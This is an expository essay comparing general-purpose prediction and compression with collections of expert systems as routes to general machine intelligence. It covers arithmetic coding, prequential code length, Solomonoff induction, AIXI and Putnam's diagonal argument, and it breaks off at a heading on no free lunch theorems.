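# General-purpose compression and collections of expert systems as routes to general machine intelligence

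## Two proposed routes to general machine intelligence

General machine intelligence is a machine's ability to perform well across a wide range of tasks, including tasks nobody specifically prepared it for. Researchers have proposed two broad ways of building it. One is to train a single system to predict every kind of data, which amounts to training it to compress that data, and to keep making the system more powerful. The other is to build programs, each expert in one narrow domain, and then broaden or combine them until they cover nearly all tasks.

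In a 2011 online discussion of machine intelligence, Tim Tyler described two visions of the path to it. One was to broaden narrow systems. The other, which Tyler called "forecasting first", was for general forecasting systems to grow in power. Tyler expected both visions to matter, but promoted forecasting first partly for technical reasons and partly because it was getting so little attention. The discussion concerned the doctoral thesis of Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Legg defended the thesis in June 2008 at the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI). According to USI's notice of the defence, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the thesis was about AIXI, a theoretical model of an optimal agent that combines universal sequence prediction with decision theory.

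Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, began the November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* with a similar contrast between general-purpose compression and collections of expert systems. Pachocki observes that modern AI might look from afar like the software of earlier decades, with a diverse set of techniques aimed at specific capabilities. Pachocki accepts that the techniques vary but argues that they are mostly "harnessing" intelligence, which comes from the simpler and less interpretable process of training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data.

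Tyler was guessing which route would lead to machines that did not yet exist, while Pachocki is explaining where the abilities of existing machines came from. The word "mostly" in Pachocki's explanation leaves open how much the harness contributes. If it contributes a tenth of what a system can do, the explanation is close to forecasting first, but if it contributes half, the explanation is a mixture of the two routes.

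### The vocabulary

Compression re-encodes data in fewer bits. Here it is lossless unless stated otherwise, meaning that a decoder can recover the original exactly. For example, a program can compress a contract that repeats a phrase forty times by replacing the later copies with short pointers to an earlier one.

Prediction means assigning probabilities to what comes next. After the words "the kettle began to", a good predictor of English puts most of its probability on "boil", "whistle" and a few others. Predictors are usually scored by their prediction loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability they assigned to what actually came next. Perplexity, the word in Pachocki's title, is the exponential of that loss. A perplexity of four corresponds roughly to the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely options.

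Good prediction makes good compression possible because an encoder can assign its shortest codes to the text the predictor rates most likely. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, tested this on a megabyte of English news from 2026. The standard utility gzip reduced the news from 8 bits per byte to about 3.0, or roughly 380 kilobytes in total. Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, reduced it to about 0.6 bits per byte, or roughly 75 kilobytes. Greene goes on to count the size of the language model itself, which the decoder also needs and which is thousands of times larger than the news.

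An expert system is a program that solves problems in one domain by applying rules taken from human experts. MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious bacterial infections. The knowledge base of such a system is its store of facts and rules, which the designers keep apart from the program that reasons with them. One rule in MYCIN's knowledge base ran, in effect: if the organism is rod-shaped, Gram-negative and able to grow without oxygen, there is some evidence that it is *Bacteroides*. (Tyler used "expert system" more loosely, for any narrow system focused on one problem domain. The stricter sense applies from here on.)

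Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model. The developer starts with random weights, the model's adjustable numbers, and feeds in a long sequence of text. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The training program then computes the loss and adjusts the weights to make the true sequence more probable. A model trained this way on millions of news articles has repeatedly predicted how sentences about events such as elections and floods continue.

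Post-training is everything done to the model afterwards to shape its behaviour. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks whose outcomes can be scored and is rewarded for doing well. For example, a developer may reward the model when a program it writes passes a set of tests.

General intelligence is a matter of degree and does not require being the best at anything. An office worker who can learn an unfamiliar filing system and calm an angry customer has a fair amount of it, while a chess engine that beats every grandmaster lacks it.

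### Measure, method and definition

People who link intelligence with compression may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often treated as evidence for another.

The mildest claim is that compression *measures* intelligence, so a system that compresses suitable data better than another is probably more intelligent. Pachocki relies on this claim in proposing perplexity as a metric that AI developers could share and build safety standards around. OpenAI released its own figures with the proposal. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes these figures as covering 13 models tested on a fixed sample of the company's code.

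Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the proposal but raised two difficulties in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). The metric covers only pretraining, so it misses "at least half the picture". Scores also depend on the developer's data and on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, which makes it hard to compare models from different companies. Comparing models within one family reduces the second difficulty but not the first, and Mowshowitz thinks such comparisons would be useful enough to begin with.

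Another, older objection to the measure is that a lot of compression takes very little intelligence. Gzip shortens a file by spotting repeated strings, and a developer could improve a compression score for some time by getting better at finding such regularities. A defender can answer that once every serious competitor has exploited the repeated strings and common spellings, the remaining savings have to come from grammar, facts, or following an argument. That answer is plausible for rich data such as books or code, but much weaker for data such as web server logs. The measurement claim therefore always depends on which data is used.

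The claim about *method* is that training a system to compress is a way to make it intelligent, and perhaps the best way. Pachocki also makes this claim when tracing the intelligence of current models back to the training of a compressor. It could be true even if the claim about measurement is false, as Mowshowitz's reading of the OpenAI figures shows. On that reading, pretraining at OpenAI hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and nearly all the progress came from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length before answering. If that is right, perplexity was a poor measure over those years, since it barely changed while the models improved. This is weaker evidence against the method, because all that post-training started from a pretrained model, and the figures give no reason to think it would have worked without one.

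Daniel Burfoot took the opposite combination of views in his draft book *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011). He held that compression was the best measure of understanding but thought general-purpose compressors were far out of reach, and he wanted researchers to build specialised ones for text, images, speech and so on.

The strongest claim is that compression *defines* intelligence. One clear counterexample would refute it, and candidates are easy to construct. One is a system that perfectly predicts the next move in any chess game but never chooses a move itself. Some people would call it intelligent and others would call it a very good table of probabilities. AIXI, the model in Legg's thesis, does not settle the matter in favour of the definition, because Hutter had to add decision theory to an ideal predictor to get an agent that acts. A defender of the definition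 can reply that good choices follow from good predictions about the consequences of each option, but choosing also requires a goal and some procedure for searching through the options.

An engineer choosing between the routes needs the claim about method and can use the claim about measurement to track progress. Both claims could be true even if the definition is false. A language model that does well on a hundred examinations is evidence about the method but not about the definition.

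### What a collection may be made of

Tyler's other vision, broadening narrow systems, hides a similar ambiguity. A collection of narrow abilities can consist of quite different things.

An expert system in the strict sense consists of hand-written rules, and people widen its scope by writing more of them. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to encode common-sense knowledge by hand, is the best-known attempt to do this on a very large scale. People supply all the knowledge one entry at a time, and other people can read each entry.

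A collection of expert systems can also consist of separately trained models. For example, a telephone translation service might feed the output of a speech recogniser to a translator, and the translator's output to a speech synthesiser. These components learn from data instead of relying on hand-written grammar rules, but each needs its own data and training run, and what the translator learns does not improve the recogniser. Information can be lost between components. If the recogniser passes on only the words, the translator cannot use the speaker's tone to detect a joke, however well both components work.

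The collection can also be a set of separately trained skills within one model. A developer trains a single network on mathematics problems with checkable answers, programming tasks with tests, customer-service conversations with a grader, and many other kinds of task. The skills share the same weights, so training in one may improve or damage another. The result looks like a single general system, but whether it is one depends on how far the training in each skill carries over to kinds of task it was not trained on.

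The historical evidence that writing rules is laborious counts against hand-written collections of expert systems, but not against collections of trained models. A sceptic about pure prediction can describe current language models as collections of trained skills on a pretrained base, because they go through post-training on many separate tasks. Pachocki would call the same post-training a harness. The two descriptions fit the same procedure and differ only on the factual question of how much of the final ability the model already had before post-training.

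### How to compare the routes

Both routes aim directly at breadth, the number of kinds of task a system can do to a useful standard. Breadth is an obvious criterion for general intelligence but not a sufficient one, because a long enough list of narrow programs could score well on it and still fail at a task that isn't on the list.

Evaluations therefore need to include tasks the system was not prepared for. An engineer can identify such tasks fairly easily for an expert system by checking whether any rule covers the case. This is harder for a model pretrained on much of the internet, because the supposedly new task may be in its training data. Greene faced a small version of this problem and chose two of the three test texts, the 2026 news and a papal encyclical published in May 2026, because they appeared a year after the release of the Qwen3 weights. Publication dates can help show that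 a particular text is new to a model, but they are less useful for showing that a kind of task is new, since a new article may resemble very old ones.

The relevant comparison between the two routes is the resources each added domain requires, rather than the total. An expert system in a new field requires interviews with specialists and months of writing rules, and the tenth field may take about as much work as the first. A general predictor requires enormous amounts of data and computing power at the start, but its advocates hope that each further domain will then require almost nothing more. If every new domain needs its own round of post-training, much of that advantage disappears.

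Reliability covers both how often a system is right within its domain and how it fails. Expert systems have a reputation for brittleness, meaning they tend to fail abruptly on cases just outside those their builders had in mind. But Tyler conceded that a narrow system would probably do somewhat better at its one problem than a general system would. That advantage may matter more to a hospital or an airline than any amount of breadth.

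The last criterion is whether people can inspect the result. A physician could read MYCIN's rules and object to one of them, but nobody can read a pretrained network that way. Pachocki, who favours pretraining, describes the training process as the less interpretable one. It is not yet clear how much of the advantage remains when a knowledge base grows to millions of interacting entries.

A system can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. Few real systems belong wholly to one route, so the routes are better thought of as the ends of a range. A program like MYCIN, which applies hand-written rules to one domain, is near one end. An ideal predictor that starts with no knowledge of any particular domain is at the other, but it exists only in theory. The range between them includes specialised compressors joined into a broader one, general predictors that use a calculator for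 arithmetic, and pretrained models given extensive task-by-task training. Tyler saw links in both directions, since each specialised compressor captures a little of a more general intelligence, and a general system, once it exists, can build whatever narrow systems people need.

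## Why good prediction and good compression are the same task

A compressor replaces each message with a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and the codewords cannot all be short. Suppose that no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a decoder can always tell where one ends. The one-bit codeword 0 then uses up half of all possible bit strings, because no other codeword may start with 0. A two-bit codeword uses up a quarter, and a codeword of L bits uses up 2^(−L). These shares can add up to at most one, a limit called Kraft's inequality. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that every such code therefore implies a probability distribution over messages, and vice versa.

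Under that correspondence, an event with probability p should be encoded in −log₂ p bits, which is called its surprisal. An event with probability one half takes 1 bit, one with probability one in a thousand takes about 10, and one with probability 0.9 takes only about 0.15. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can use fewer bits on average than this rule when the probabilities are the true ones. This average is the entropy of the source.

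But a codeword cannot be 0.15 bits long, so a code that encodes symbols one at a time must use at least one bit for each, however predictable the symbol is. Arithmetic coding avoids this limit by producing a single codeword for the whole message.

### A worked example

An encoder can compress the message ABCA, written in an alphabet of four letters, A to D, by starting with the interval from 0 to 1. It divides the interval among the letters in alphabetical order, giving each a piece as wide as its predicted probability. It keeps the piece for the message's first letter, A, then gets new probabilities from the predictor and divides that piece in proportion to them for the next letter.

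| Letter | Predicted probability | Cost in bits | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.152 | 0 to 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.322 | 0.09 to 0.81 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.234 to 0.594 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.152 | 0.234 to 0.558 |

(In the second row the predictor gave A a probability of 0.1, so B's piece starts a tenth of the way along. In the third it gave A and B 0.2 between them.)

The last interval is 0.324 wide, which is the product of the four probabilities. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, −log₂ 0.324, about 1.63 bits, is the sum of −log₂ p over the four letters. The encoder now needs a bit string for which every binary fraction beginning with it lies inside the interval. Binary fractions that begin 01 run from 0.25 to 0.5, which fits, so the compressed message is 01. An encoder without a predictor, treating the four letters as equally likely, would use 2 bits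 a letter, or 8 bits in total.

The decoder runs the same predictor. The numbers beginning 01 fall in A's piece of the first division, so the decoder writes down A, updates the predictor, divides that piece and finds B. It stops after four letters if the length was set in advance, and otherwise at an end marker.

The rounding from 1.63 to 2 bits happens once per message. An interval of width w always has room for a codeword shorter than −log₂ w + 2 bits, which the encoder can find by truncating the binary expansion of the interval's midpoint. The overhead of less than two bits matters for a four-letter message but is negligible for a novel.

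Poor predictions make compressed data longer. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, which gives it an entropy of 0.97 bits per toss. A predictor that gives heads a 50 percent chance uses 1 bit per toss. One that gives heads a 90 percent chance uses 1.42 bits on average, so its compressed record is longer than a plain list of the tosses. *Language Modeling is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) reports the same effect in language models used as compressors. Chinchilla 1B, a DeepMind model with a billion parameters, turned random bytes into output 8.8 percent larger than the input, because it predicted patterns that the data didn't contain.

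Pretraining minimises this code length, since the prediction loss is the average surprisal per token. In the example, the average is 1.63 / 4, or 0.41 bits per letter, and the perplexity is 2^0.41, or about 1.33, compared with 4 for the uniform guess. Training code usually uses natural logarithms and reports the loss in nats, which differ from bits only by a constant factor. Any change to the weights that lowers the loss on a text also shortens its arithmetic code, although training doesn't involve writing out that code.

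### What to count

The figure of 1.63 bits assumes that the decoder already has the predictor. This is reasonable when both sides installed the same program long ago, but it makes cheating possible. A predictor that contains the message can give it a probability of 1 and "compress" it to zero bits.

Neural networks can memorize their training labels. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) point to image classifiers that reach 100 percent accuracy on randomly assigned training labels. Random labels are almost always incompressible, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sets of labels, so the network has only moved the labels from the message into its weights.

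One protection is to measure the loss on data the model has not seen. The other is to add the size of the model to the size of the compressed data. The perplexity figures that OpenAI published with Pachocki's essay don't include the size of the weights, so they are a valid measure of compression only if the test code was new to the models.

In a two-part code, the sender transmits the model's weights and then the data encoded with them, so the weights count toward the compressed size. Greene found that the smallest Qwen3 model, whose weights take up 600 megabytes, needed about 4,800 bits per byte for the megabyte of news when the weights were included, or 600 times the size of the uncompressed text. Greene estimated that the model would compress better than zstd, a standard compression program, only on more than about 2.9 gigabytes of similar text.

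Delétang and colleagues ran into the same problem with a gigabyte of Wikipedia. Chinchilla 70B compressed it to 8.3 percent of its size, but with the weights included the total was 140 times the original. A small network with 3.2 million parameters, which they had trained on the first tenth of the same file, compressed it to 17.0 percent without the weights and 17.7 percent with them. When the weights are counted, the best model size depends on the amount of data, and a very large model saves more space than its weights take up only on terabytes of data. Pretraining data does run to terabytes, so counting the weights hurts the case for language models as compressors less than these tests suggest.

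The length of a prequential code accounts for the model, even though the sender never transmits it. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained network, random seed and training program. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the untrained network's predictions, which are poor, so the batch takes many bits. The receiver decodes the batch, and both train their copies of the network on it. They end up with identical weights and use the improved network for the next batch. By the end, the receiver has all the data and a fully trained model.

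The total compressed length is the sum of the losses on each batch, measured just before the network trained on it. This is the area under the curve of loss against training steps. Strictly, as *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out, the total should also include the length of the learning program, but that program is tiny compared with the weights.

Whether a model appears to compress data well can depend on the code used. Blier and Ollivier measured how many bits it takes to send the labels for MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, to a receiver who already has the images. A plain list of labels takes 199 kilobits. A two-part code took more than 8,600 kilobits because it had to include the model's weights, so a very accurate classifier appeared to compress the labels badly. The prequential code took 4.1 kilobits. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of 50,000 small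 photographs, the prequential code took 45 kilobits, compared with 166 for the plain list.

The prequential code makes training itself a form of compression, because a training run that goes through its data once computes, batch by batch, every probability the encoder would need. A second pass over the same data doesn't compress it further, since the receiver already has it.

A model that learns faster also has a shorter code length, so two models could finish with the same loss and still have very different code lengths. In the CIFAR-10 test, the best network used fewer bits per label than the plain list after about 1,000 images, but it needed 5,000 images to make up for the extra bits it had used at the start.

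The part of the area above the final loss is the number of extra bits needed to send the data to a receiver who has to learn along the way, compared with one who has the trained model from the start. Blier and Ollivier interpret it as the amount of information about the data that the weights contain. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. The area is close to zero for random data, where the loss never falls, and small for a trivial pattern, where the loss falls almost at once. It is large only when the data has a lot of learnable structure, which keeps the loss falling for a long time.

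The paper treats the estimate as a heuristic because subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't necessarily give a bound. Yang and colleagues have since justified part of it by proving that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected value of this difference is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights.

### From a compressor back to a predictor

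Turning a compressor into a predictor can take an enormous amount of computation. A codeword of L bits implies a probability of 2^(−L), so any compressor assigns a probability to every complete message. But a predictor has to give probabilities for the next symbol, so it must add up the implied probabilities of all the messages that continue with each possible symbol. With an alphabet of four letters and a hundred positions still to fill, there are about 10^60 continuations.

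Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, worked out when there is a shortcut. It depends on whether the compressor is monotone, meaning that if one message comes before another in dictionary order, its codeword also comes before the other's. Arithmetic coding is monotone because it lays out its intervals alphabetically.

A predictor is δ-optimal if its expected loss over a whole message is within δ bits of the lowest possible, and a compressor is δ-optimal if its expected code length is within δ bits of the entropy. Mazor and colleagues proved that any efficient δ-optimal predictor (one whose running time is at most polynomial in the message length) yields an efficient monotone compressor that is (δ + 2)-optimal, and that any efficient δ-optimal monotone compressor yields an efficient δ-optimal predictor. Converting a predictor into a compressor and back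 therefore raises the bound on excess loss by only 2 bits per message, regardless of the message's length.

We can use arithmetic coding again to turn a predictor into a compressor. The encoder can find where a message's interval begins without listing every earlier message. It goes through the message one position at a time, and at each position it adds the probability that a message matches this one before that position and then has an alphabetically earlier letter there.

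The other half of the argument starts by feeding random bits to the decoder. A random string begins with a given codeword of L bits with probability 2^(−L), so the decoder outputs the corresponding message at least that often. A few strings may begin with no valid codeword, and the decoder maps these to the nearest message below them in the ordering. The decoder therefore generates messages at random, and the surprisal of any message under the resulting distribution is at most the length of its codeword.

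The generator can be used as a predictor because it preserves dictionary order. Messages that share a beginning are next to each other in the dictionary, so the random strings that produce them also form one unbroken block. Suppose the strings that decode to messages beginning "th" run from 0.50 to 0.60 of the way through the list of all strings, and those for "the" run from 0.52 to 0.58. The probability of "e" after "th" is then 0.06 divided by 0.10, or 0.6. For strings of a thousand bits, binary search finds each end of a block in about a thousand trial decodings, even though there are 2^1000 such strings.

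### Where the equivalence breaks down

The blocks fall apart without order, and Mazor and colleagues showed that this can be fatal. Their argument assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate. Nearly all of modern cryptography makes the same assumption, but it is unproven, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

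If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient program can tell from a truly random one. Suppose a generator stretches an n-bit seed to 2n bits, and each message is the generator's output followed by the seed. A compressor can drop the first 2n bits of each 3n-bit message and keep only the seed, because the decoder can rerun the generator to restore them. The compressed message is n bits long, which equals the entropy, so the compressor is perfect. It also scrambles the messages' order, because messages sort by the generator's output while codewords sort by the seed.

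A next-bit predictor must process the same message from left to right. The 2n pseudorandom bits come before the seed, so the predictor can do essentially no better than guess them, losing about one bit on each. Its total loss is therefore at least about 2n bits, compared with n for the compressor, and the gap grows with the length of the message.

The proof is by contradiction. A predictor that did noticeably better would have to give the generator's outputs more probability than a blind guess gives them. It could do that for only a small fraction of truly random strings, because its probabilities must add up to one. Anyone could then use its probabilities as a test to tell the generator's output from random bits, and by definition no efficient test can do that.

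Conversely, if one-way functions do not exist, even in a slightly weaker sense, any efficient compressor yields an efficient predictor that is nearly as good, whether or not the compressor preserves order. Decoding random bits still generates messages with the right probabilities, and a 1989 result by Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby provides the next-bit predictions.

Pachocki describes a compressor as "equivalently" a predictor. This holds for language models, because they are already predictors and arithmetic coding turns them into order-preserving compressors. But an excellent compressor does not necessarily contain an excellent next-token predictor.

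It is less clear how much the order of the data matters in ordinary documents, since few consist of pseudorandom bits followed by their seed, but milder effects do occur. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* cites experiments in which models compressed English better from left to right than in reverse. It also gives the example of a text containing two primes and their product. A predictor that reads the primes first can multiply them to predict the product, but one that reads the product first must factor it to predict the primes. Order would not change the total compressed length for an observer with unlimited computing power.

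### Why gzip makes a poor predictor

Researchers were building predictors from ordinary compressors long before this theorem. They usually append each possible next symbol to the text so far, compress each version, and give more probability to the symbols that add fewer bits. This works with any compressor, monotone or not. Delétang and colleagues used this method to have gzip complete the right half of each row of pixels in a photograph. The result was much noisier than Chinchilla 70B's, though neither continuation was coherent.

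One problem is that code lengths are whole numbers, so the method can only produce odds that are powers of two. Mazor and colleagues give the example of a source that emits 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. The closest available odds are two to one, which loses about 0.014 bits per symbol, or 14,000 bits over a million symbols. The conversion for monotone compressors adds no loss.

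Looking only one symbol ahead also misses most of what gzip has found. If "government" has already appeared in a text, gzip can encode the whole word in few bits the second time by pointing back to the first, but the letter "g" alone is too short for a pointer. A method that compares single letters therefore has little basis for preferring "g".

Mazor and colleagues suggest that the lack of order explains why predictors built from compressors have done so badly. This can only be part of the explanation, because gzip is also a weak compressor. On Greene's news sample, gzip needed about five times as many bits as Qwen3-14B, and a lossless conversion would have left the predictor with the same gap.

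## The ideal general predictor and its limits

A general predictor must handle data whose type is not known in advance. Ray Solomonoff described an ideal one in 1964. It is a mixture of other predictors, and a mixture of finitely many predictors is enough to show why it works.

### Mixing a finite number of predictors

Suppose an engineer has K predictors, perhaps one for English, one for Python code and one for weather records, and must compress a file without knowing what is in it. The engineer can average them. If each has a weight of 1/K, the mixture gives a complete message x the probability

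P_mix(x) = [P₁(x) + P₂(x) + … + P_K(x)] / K.

No term in the sum is negative, so P_mix(x) is at least P_i(x) / K for every predictor i. Taking −log₂ of both sides turns this into a comparison of code lengths:

−log₂ P_mix(x) ≤ −log₂ P_i(x) + log₂ K.

The mixture's code is therefore at most log₂ K bits longer than the code of whichever predictor turns out to be best. With 1,024 predictors, it is at most 10 bits longer for the whole file, regardless of the file's length. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) proves a general version that allows unequal weights, in which the mixture's code is longer than predictor i's by at most −log₂ of that predictor's weight. The result holds for every possible message, whatever its source.

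After each symbol, the mixture multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to the symbol, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose one of two predictors gives 0.9 to each symbol that occurs and the other gives 0.5. After ten symbols, the better predictor has more than 99 percent of the weight. The mixture has used 2.52 bits and the better predictor alone would have used 1.52, so the difference is just under the permitted log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

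A collection of specialists can therefore become a generalist with almost no increase in code length. The obvious method takes much more computing time, however, because it runs all K predictors on every symbol, so practical context-mixing compressors have to limit this computation. The guarantee is also only relative to the predictors in the pool. If they are all bad at Finnish, the mixture may be too.

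### Mixing every computable predictor

Solomonoff put every computable hypothesis in the pool. An infinite pool can't have equal weights, because the weights may add up to at most one. Solomonoff induction gives a program of L bits the weight 2^(−L). Kraft's inequality keeps the sum of these weights within that limit, as long as no program is the beginning of another. Encoding data with the whole pool then takes at most L bits more than encoding it with any single hypothesis whose program is L bits long.

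The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a two-line program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to a million bits. The complexity of a random source is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain an equivalent construction. Coin tosses determine each bit of a program, which then runs on a universal computer, one that can run any program. The Solomonoff probability of a text is the chance that the output begins with that text. This is the earlier trick of feeding random bits to a decoder, with a general-purpose computer as the decoder. Each additional bit halves a program's chance of turning up, so short programs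 dominate, and the coin tosses alone produce a preference for simple explanations.

For binary sequences there is a limit on how wrong the mixture can be. At each step, take the difference between the probability the mixture gives to a 1 and the true probability, and square it. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the bound: the expected total of these squares, over a sequence of any length, is at most (ln 2 / 2) times the complexity of the true source. A source that a programmer could describe in 1,000 bits therefore allows a total of at most about 347. (The derivation leaves an additive constant, which depends on the choice of universal computer, so the figure is exact only up to that constant.)

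The bound follows from the extra code length. For a source of 1,000 bits, the mixture's expected code is at most 1,000 bits (693 nats) longer than the code of someone who knows the source. This excess is the sum of the excesses at each step. By a standard inequality, the expected excess at a step, in nats, is at least twice the squared error in the probability. The squared errors therefore sum to at most half of 693, or about 347.

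Because the total is finite even for an infinite sequence, the errors must shrink toward zero. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the mixture can be off by 0.1 or more on at most about 34,700 symbols. If the source is deterministic, a wrong guess means the mixture gave the true symbol a probability of one half or less, which adds at least 0.25 to the total. The mixture can therefore make at most about 1,400 wrong guesses in an infinite sequence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the same limit as about 1.4 times the length of a program that generates the sequence.

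This is a good bound for a predictor that starts with no knowledge of any domain, but it rises in proportion to the complexity of what there is to learn. A source that takes a billion bits to describe has a bound of 347 million. Past data can greatly lower the bound on the remaining errors. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a picture with a complexity of about a million bits, repeated without end. Nearly all the errors come in the first copy. After that, the bound depends on the complexity of the source given what the predictor has already seen, which is close to zero.

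### AIXI

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model and the subject of Legg's thesis, works in cycles. In each cycle the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI applies a Solomonoff mixture to the programs that might be producing those responses. It uses the mixture to calculate the expected total reward of each possible plan, including plans that depend on what happens later, and takes the first action of the best plan. Rathmanner and Hutter report that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence.

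The guarantees for prediction do not automatically carry over to action. A weather forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever the forecast was, but an agent that never opens a door may never learn what is behind it. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) listed as unresolved whether AIXI matches Solomonoff's scheme even at pure sequence prediction. AIXI also takes the reward as given, so it doesn't help decide what a machine should be rewarded for.

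### Nobody can compute it

Calculating a Solomonoff probability requires knowing which programs would output the data. Some programs run forever without printing another symbol, and no general procedure can distinguish all of these from programs that are just slow. Kolmogorov complexity has the same problem. Any compressor gives an upper bound on it, but no general method can show that a shorter program doesn't exist.

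Solomonoff replied that the ideal can still serve as a "gold standard". Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect chess, which would require searching every line of play to the end of the game. Nobody can do that, but Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with a far smaller search. Rathmanner and Hutter point to several approximations of Solomonoff's ideal. Leonid Levin's version of complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, which excludes programs that run forever. Context tree weighting mixes all the trees, up to a chosen depth, that predict the next bit from the last few. The number of such trees grows doubly exponentially with the depth, but the algorithm computes the weighted mixture exactly using a single tree, without running each predictor separately. Researchers have combined this method with a random search over plans to build a working agent, MC-AIXI-CTW.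 Still, Rathmanner and Hutter concede that the available approximations are infeasible, fairly crude or limited.

Sterkenburg doubts that it means much to call a predictor an "approximation" of Solomonoff's. For any computable predictor, even a terrible one, somebody could design a universal computer and a time limit under which it counts as an approximation. On this view, the advice to approximate the ideal is little more than advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible.

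That criticism seems right, and the chess comparison doesn't answer it. A chess programmer can check a shallow search against the rules and, in simple endgames, against perfect play, but nobody has Solomonoff's probabilities to check a predictor against. The perfect predictor can't be built because it is uncomputable. Language models never depended on building it, but its guarantees don't apply to them either, so their advocates have to rely on how well the models actually predict.

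### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no predictor can be both computable and universal. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) recounts that he was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, which Putnam took to be aiming at a "universal learning machine".

Every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Because the predictor is a program, another program can build such a sequence by running the predictor on the symbols so far and, at each step, adding whichever symbol it considers less likely. For example, a predictor that always bets on the more common symbol so far, and on 0 in a tie, gets every symbol of 101010… wrong. Its designer can add a rule for alternating symbols, but the same method then produces a new sequence that defeats the improved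 version. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) quotes Putnam's conclusion that there cannot be a "cleverest learning machine", since for every machine another can learn everything it learns and more.

This does not contradict the mixture bound. A mixture of all computable predictors does nearly as well as any of them, but it isn't computable, so it isn't in the pool. Levin found an apparent way around this by widening the pool to include probabilities that a program can only approximate from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value. The wider pool contains a universal mixture.

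Sterkenburg (2026) argues that the failure occurs at the moment of prediction. The probability of the next symbol is a ratio of two of these quantities. As the estimates of both rise, the ratio can move either way, so nobody knows how close the current value is to the true one. A user has to stop and make a prediction. If a computable rule decides when to stop, Putnam's construction defeats the predictor. If no computable rule does, the user isn't following a method that a machine could carry out. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method can exist.

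I don't expect this argument to trouble anyone training a language model to predict books and code. The sequence that defeats a predictor has to come from a source that runs a copy of that predictor and does the opposite of what it predicts, and the weather doesn't do this. A spammer with a copy of a spam filter can do something similar by trying out messages until one gets through. The argument has some practical force in such contests, but otherwise it counts only against the claim that a predictor is perfect.

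### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. After ten zeros, a Solomonoff predictor based on a language like Python predicts another zero, because a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. But Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that in a strange enough language the second program is shorter, so a predictor based on that language predicts a one. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any short text and any continuation, there is some universal computer that would make the predictor favor that continuation.

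The usual reply is that the difference is bounded. A program in one language can run programs in another by including an interpreter, so complexities in the two languages differ by no more than an interpreter's length. An interpreter of 100,000 bits would raise the ceiling on squared error by about 34,700, which is a large increase for a short text but a negligible one over a trillion symbols. With enough data from a computable source, predictors based on different languages come to agree, with probability one. Rathmanner and Hutter add that a predictor could read all of existing science before it starts on a new problem, so even a short question would come at the end of a very long text. Pretraining puts a language model in a somewhat similar position.

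Neth's dilemma is that the two standard defenses of the ideal predictor can't be used together. Defenders answer the charge that it is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations, and the charge that its choice of language is arbitrary by pointing to eventual agreement between predictors that use different languages. But computable approximations don't always come to agree, so a predictor that can be run comes without a guarantee that the choice of language eventually stops mattering. One way out would be to find a language that is natural in some formal sense. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* called this the most important open problem in the field and probably the hardest.

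Unlike Putnam's argument, this objection applies to everyday engineering. The network's architecture, tokenizer and training procedure have the same role as the language, because they make some patterns easier to learn than others. No theorem shows which choices are right, but developers can try several and compare the losses, which isn't possible in the philosophical version of the problem.

### No free lunch

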